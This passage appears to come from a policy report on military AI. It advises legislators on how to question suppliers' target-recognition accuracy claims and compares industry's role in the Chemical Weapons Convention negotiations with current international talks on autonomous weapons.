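| In what terrain, weather and light, and from what angles, did the test take place? | Results for each condition | None resembles the planned use |
| Did anyone leave out unclear images or uncertain answers? | The rules for leaving them out, with dates | Someone wrote the rules after seeing the results |
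| Which version did the testers use? | The version history | An older one, with no retest since retraining |
| Who chose the images and scored the answers? | The test plan and the tester's contract | The company did both, and refuses an outside test |

The question about flights matters because consecutive video frames are almost identical. If engineers train the software on one frame and test it on the next, the result mostly measures how well it has memorised its training images.

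The angle of view can matter just as much. In 2021 an Air Force general described a target recogniser that worked well in perfect conditions. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, engineers had trained it to find a single missile seen at a slant, then used it to look for several from almost directly above. The software put its own success rate at 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, but the real rate was about 25%. A company therefore can't prove that its software is accurate by citing the software's own confidence scores.

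Members should also ask how well soldiers do at the same task. Toh and Ayoub cite figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 for the Pentagon's Maven programme. Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow, while soldiers did so 84% of the time. Recognition software has improved since then, but a supplier still has to show that its product performs better in the same weather than the people it would assist or replace.

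Suppose the company answers honestly that its own staff took 2,000 images on three clear days at one range, half of tanks and half of army trucks, and that the software correctly identified 99% of each. This result shows only that the software can tell those tanks from those trucks on a clear day. In a town where 1 object in 1,000 is a tank, only about 9% of its tank alarms would be correct at the same error rates. The real error rates would probably be worse, because the test contained no buses, tractors or snow.

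The committee should then disregard the 99% figure and ask for a new trial. Testers whom the company did not choose would pick the images, include civilian traffic from the places where the army expects to fight, and keep the images secret until the trial. The product may turn out to be good, but until the trial is complete, the register should record that the company claimed 99% accuracy and that the committee did not rely on this claim, because nobody had tested the software on civilian vehicles.

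## Industry in treaty negotiations: chemical weapons and military AI

Diplomats who negotiate weapons treaties also take advice from companies the treaties would affect. The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Chemical manufacturers helped shape its inspection rules and then supported it.

### How chemical makers came to support a ban

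The chemical industry at first opposed treaty limits on chemical weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) recounts that part of the American industry made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States ratified the protocol only in 1975.

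Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam convinced chemical manufacturers that military work could ruin their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American capacity, began to support negotiations on a full ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted a say in the treaty's terms, and opposing it would have looked terrible.

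At about the same time, in 1979–80, states reached an understanding that the ban would be comprehensive, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a UN guide to the talks. The main obstacle was checking compliance. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses (one used to make mustard gas is also a solvent in ballpoint ink), so inspectors would have to enter ordinary factories. Until 1987 the Soviet Union insisted on a right to refuse inspections requested by another country.

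The association's board formally committed to the treaty in October 1987, two months after the Soviet Union gave up that demand. Bernauer attributes the industry's late interest to the sudden prospect of an agreement. The companies therefore deserve some credit for making the inspections workable, but not for the decision to ban the weapons.

### The Canberra conference and the trial inspections

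In September 1989 Australia brought governments and manufacturers together in Canberra. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* reports that the foreign minister, Gareth Evans, called the conference to break an impasse in the treaty talks. Bernauer, writing at the time, shows that it was first meant to discuss trade in ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. Developing countries feared that this would lead to export controls that held back their industries, so Australia changed the theme to support for the treaty.

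Delegates from 66 states came to Canberra, along with representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production. The Los Angeles Times article *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the big producers had previously been divided over inspections. At the meeting, they jointly promised to work with governments towards a global ban and agreed to set up an industry forum in Geneva to give the negotiators practical advice. The American association announced a programme under which 175 firms would voluntarily report suspicious orders to the government.

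Trial inspections at working plants were a better test of whether the treaty could work than a joint pledge, which is easy to make. The archive CBW Events lists an Australian paper on one such trial from June 1986. West Germany held another on 9 February 1989, at a plant that made several products, including a chemical the draft treaty would control. Its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the body negotiating the treaty, describes the visit as a check that the plant was not producing weapons. A trial at a cooperative plant can show which draft rules are impractical while diplomats can still change them, though it cannot show that inspectors would catch a determined cheat.

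### What the companies gained and conceded

Manufacturers worried most about losing trade secrets to inspectors from rival economies. The treaty limits this risk by giving plants notice of routine inspections and restricting their length. A plant that makes chemicals with moderate civilian use and some potential as weapons gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 96 hours. A plant that makes chemicals in heavy civilian use gets 120 hours' notice, and the inspection can last up to 24 hours. Neither kind of plant has to accept more than two routine inspections a year. Companies can cover sensitive equipment, and governments can negotiate what inspectors may see at a particular plant.

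In return for influence over the procedures, companies accepted foreign inspectors, annual reports on the chemicals they make, and the cost of both. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the paperwork to be a greater burden for small firms. Companies also gained a better public image and the prospect of easier exports to other member states.

In June 1991 the manufacturers even asked for more inspections than governments wanted. The draft rules concentrated on plants that handled particular dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The industry proposed random inspections of any plant, anywhere, that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have helped the companies by spreading the burden to foreign competitors, but it would also have made hiding weapons production in an ordinary factory riskier. The negotiators adopted only part of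 the idea. The US government liked it at first, then worried about inspectors visiting sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young industries.

American negotiators often cited trade secrets when they argued for limits on inspections, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, protecting national-security secrets was a much greater problem in the talks. When a defence ministry says that its suppliers cannot accept an inspection, legislators should therefore ask the suppliers themselves.

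The safeguards seem to have worked reasonably well. DFAT's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* reports that inspectors could do their job without exposing confidential information. That is the Australian government's account of its own programme, but the treaty has also kept broad support since it took effect in 1997, and the organisation that runs it has 193 member states.

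### Does the precedent fit military AI?

Four conditions made the chemical companies' help credible, and military AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| States had already chosen the rule | Mostly | No |
| Companies had little to lose from it | Yes, for the large Western manufacturers | Partly true of frontier developers, untrue of defence AI firms |
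| Inspectors could test what companies told them | Mostly | Yes for error rates, hardly for who chose a target |
| Companies spoke for nearly the whole industry | About 95% of world production | No, because suppliers want different rules |

In January 1989, eight months before the Canberra conference, 149 states met in Paris and called for an early and comprehensive ban on chemical weapons. Governments were therefore not asking manufacturers whether armies should keep nerve gas. Some questions were still open when the companies joined in. Congress's audit office, GAO (1991), noted that the American president did not agree until May 1991 to renounce chemical retaliation once the treaty took effect. With autonomous weapons, states still disagree about what to forbid, so a company that advises them is also advising on the size of its own market.

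The chemical industry's history suggests that financial interests affect whether companies support a weapons ban. The industry lobbied against the 1925 Geneva Protocol when some of its members made poison gas, and its leading association supported a ban after its members had stopped making such weapons. Public opinion had also changed, so the loss of sales can't fully explain the shift.

Military work brings in little revenue for frontier developers such as Anthropic, as it did for the chemical makers of 1989. Defence AI firms have far more at stake than either group. Unlike the chemical makers, which had left the weapons business, several AI developers are expanding their military work. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Luke Barnes of New York University, who fears that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom".

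The comparison is weakest on inspection. Making nerve agent takes a plant, ingredients and storage, all of which inspectors can examine. Even so, the American manufacturers said in 1987 that a foolproof system of routine inspection was not feasible. An autonomous drone can look identical to one whose operator chooses every target, and a software update can turn one into the other after the inspectors have left.

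Hiebert reports that OpenAI's national security chief argued that the company's Pentagon deal keeps its models out of weapons because they run only in the cloud, whereas autonomous systems need a model on the device. Inspectors could check part of this claim by finding out where a model runs. But the claim doesn't cover the open-weight models that OpenAI lets anyone download, and a model in the cloud can still choose a target for a drone that has a working link.

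The chemical treaty's definition of a weapon is a more useful model. The treaty covers any toxic chemical without a legitimate civilian use in the quantity produced, so a new poison is banned before anyone adds it to a list. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise define them by function. Proving a violation would be harder, though. A tonne of nerve agent is good evidence of its purpose, but the number of copies of a program is very weak evidence, because software costs almost nothing to copy.

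Chemical manufacturers could accept inspections more easily because their competitors had to accept them too. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) describes similar reasoning at Anthropic. In February, the company dropped a binding promise to pause development if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

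A treaty binds governments, so each legislature then has to pass laws that bind companies. Sofi points out that the chemical weapons organisation cannot make an AI developer hand over its tests of whether a model helps people build chemical weapons. Even a strong treaty on military AI would leave much of the work of regulating companies to national legislators.

### Three sets of talks

Companies have taken part in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, alongside governments, researchers and campaigners, since the first was held in The Hague in 2023. According to SIPRI, *Pathways to Action*, the outcome document of the 2026 summit in Spain, urges states to work more closely with industry on putting principles into practice. It also draws on the work of an expert commission that wanted to ensure AI systems could never authorise a nuclear strike.

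Support for the summits has fallen. More than 60 countries endorsed the 2024 text in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 participants endorsed *Pathways to Action*. The United States, which had backed the Seoul text, and China, which had backed the one from The Hague, both rejected it, as did Russia and Israel. Companies have a recognised place in this process, but its latest text is not binding and lacks the support of the leading military powers.

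In a separate process, the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general in 2024 to collect views on military AI from states, industry and others. Many states replied that companies could keep the rules technically realistic, but states also stressed that decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states". On 30 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution that sets up structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, where states are due to discuss what they want the rules to achieve.

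The third set of talks concerns autonomous weapons specifically and comes closest to a treaty. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. By September 2026 the members had agreed on elements of a possible text. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that more than 70 states were ready to start negotiating a binding treaty. The institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, called negotiations "the clear next step", but governments that accepted the draft elements may not want them to become law.

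Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Even if all 98 belong to the convention, they make up only 77% of its members, and the consensus rule requires every member to agree.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker deal. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the measures they propose could be binding or optional. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The UN's disarmament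 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the deal a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding one that year.

Campaigners complain that states have now discussed autonomous weapons for 14 years. The chemical weapons talks took about two decades, so slow progress does not mean the effort is hopeless. But those talks sped up after the Soviet Union changed its position on inspections, the Cold War waned and Iraq used gas on a large scale. Better technical advice caused none of these events, and it is unlikely to change the American or Russian position on a binding treaty either.

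### A seat for companies, and decisions for states

Companies have a good claim to be heard, because diplomats can write rules that nobody can apply. Will Carpenter, who led the American manufacturers' working group, said its advice helped "to bring the diplomats to reality". He was praising his own group, but the Office of Technology Assessment credits industry experts with helping shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. Bernauer adds that early dialogue with industry can remove opposition before a treaty reaches national parliaments. A company left out of the talks can still lobby at home, as the gas makers did after 1925.

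*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) introduces a new initiative whose organisers want governments, AI firms and others to shape the technology jointly. That makes sense for testing methods or record-keeping, but governments should decide whether a machine may select a person as a target, because they are responsible for what their armies do.

Even if only states vote, a small delegation without its own engineers may have to rely on a supplier's account of what is feasible. Suppliers also depend on their home governments. After what happened to Anthropic, an American company with Pentagon contracts would have reason to avoid contradicting the US government in Geneva. Giving it a seat could in effect give the United States a second voice.

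Industry's role in the chemical weapons talks worked fairly well. Companies advised the negotiators through their own forum and through their governments, while states made the decisions. For the dialogues in 2027 and 2028, states could begin by asking companies for written answers to factual questions and for help with trial inspections. They do not need to settle every aim first, since Australia reported on its trial inspection seven years before the chemical treaty was ready to sign.

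A trial for autonomous weapons could use a loitering munition without a warhead. Its maker would fly it 20 times, with the operator selecting the target on some flights and the munition's software selecting it on the rest. Inspectors from another country would then examine the hardware, software and logs and try to tell the two kinds of flight apart. If they did little better than guessing, negotiators would know that a treaty could not rely on inspections to enforce that distinction.
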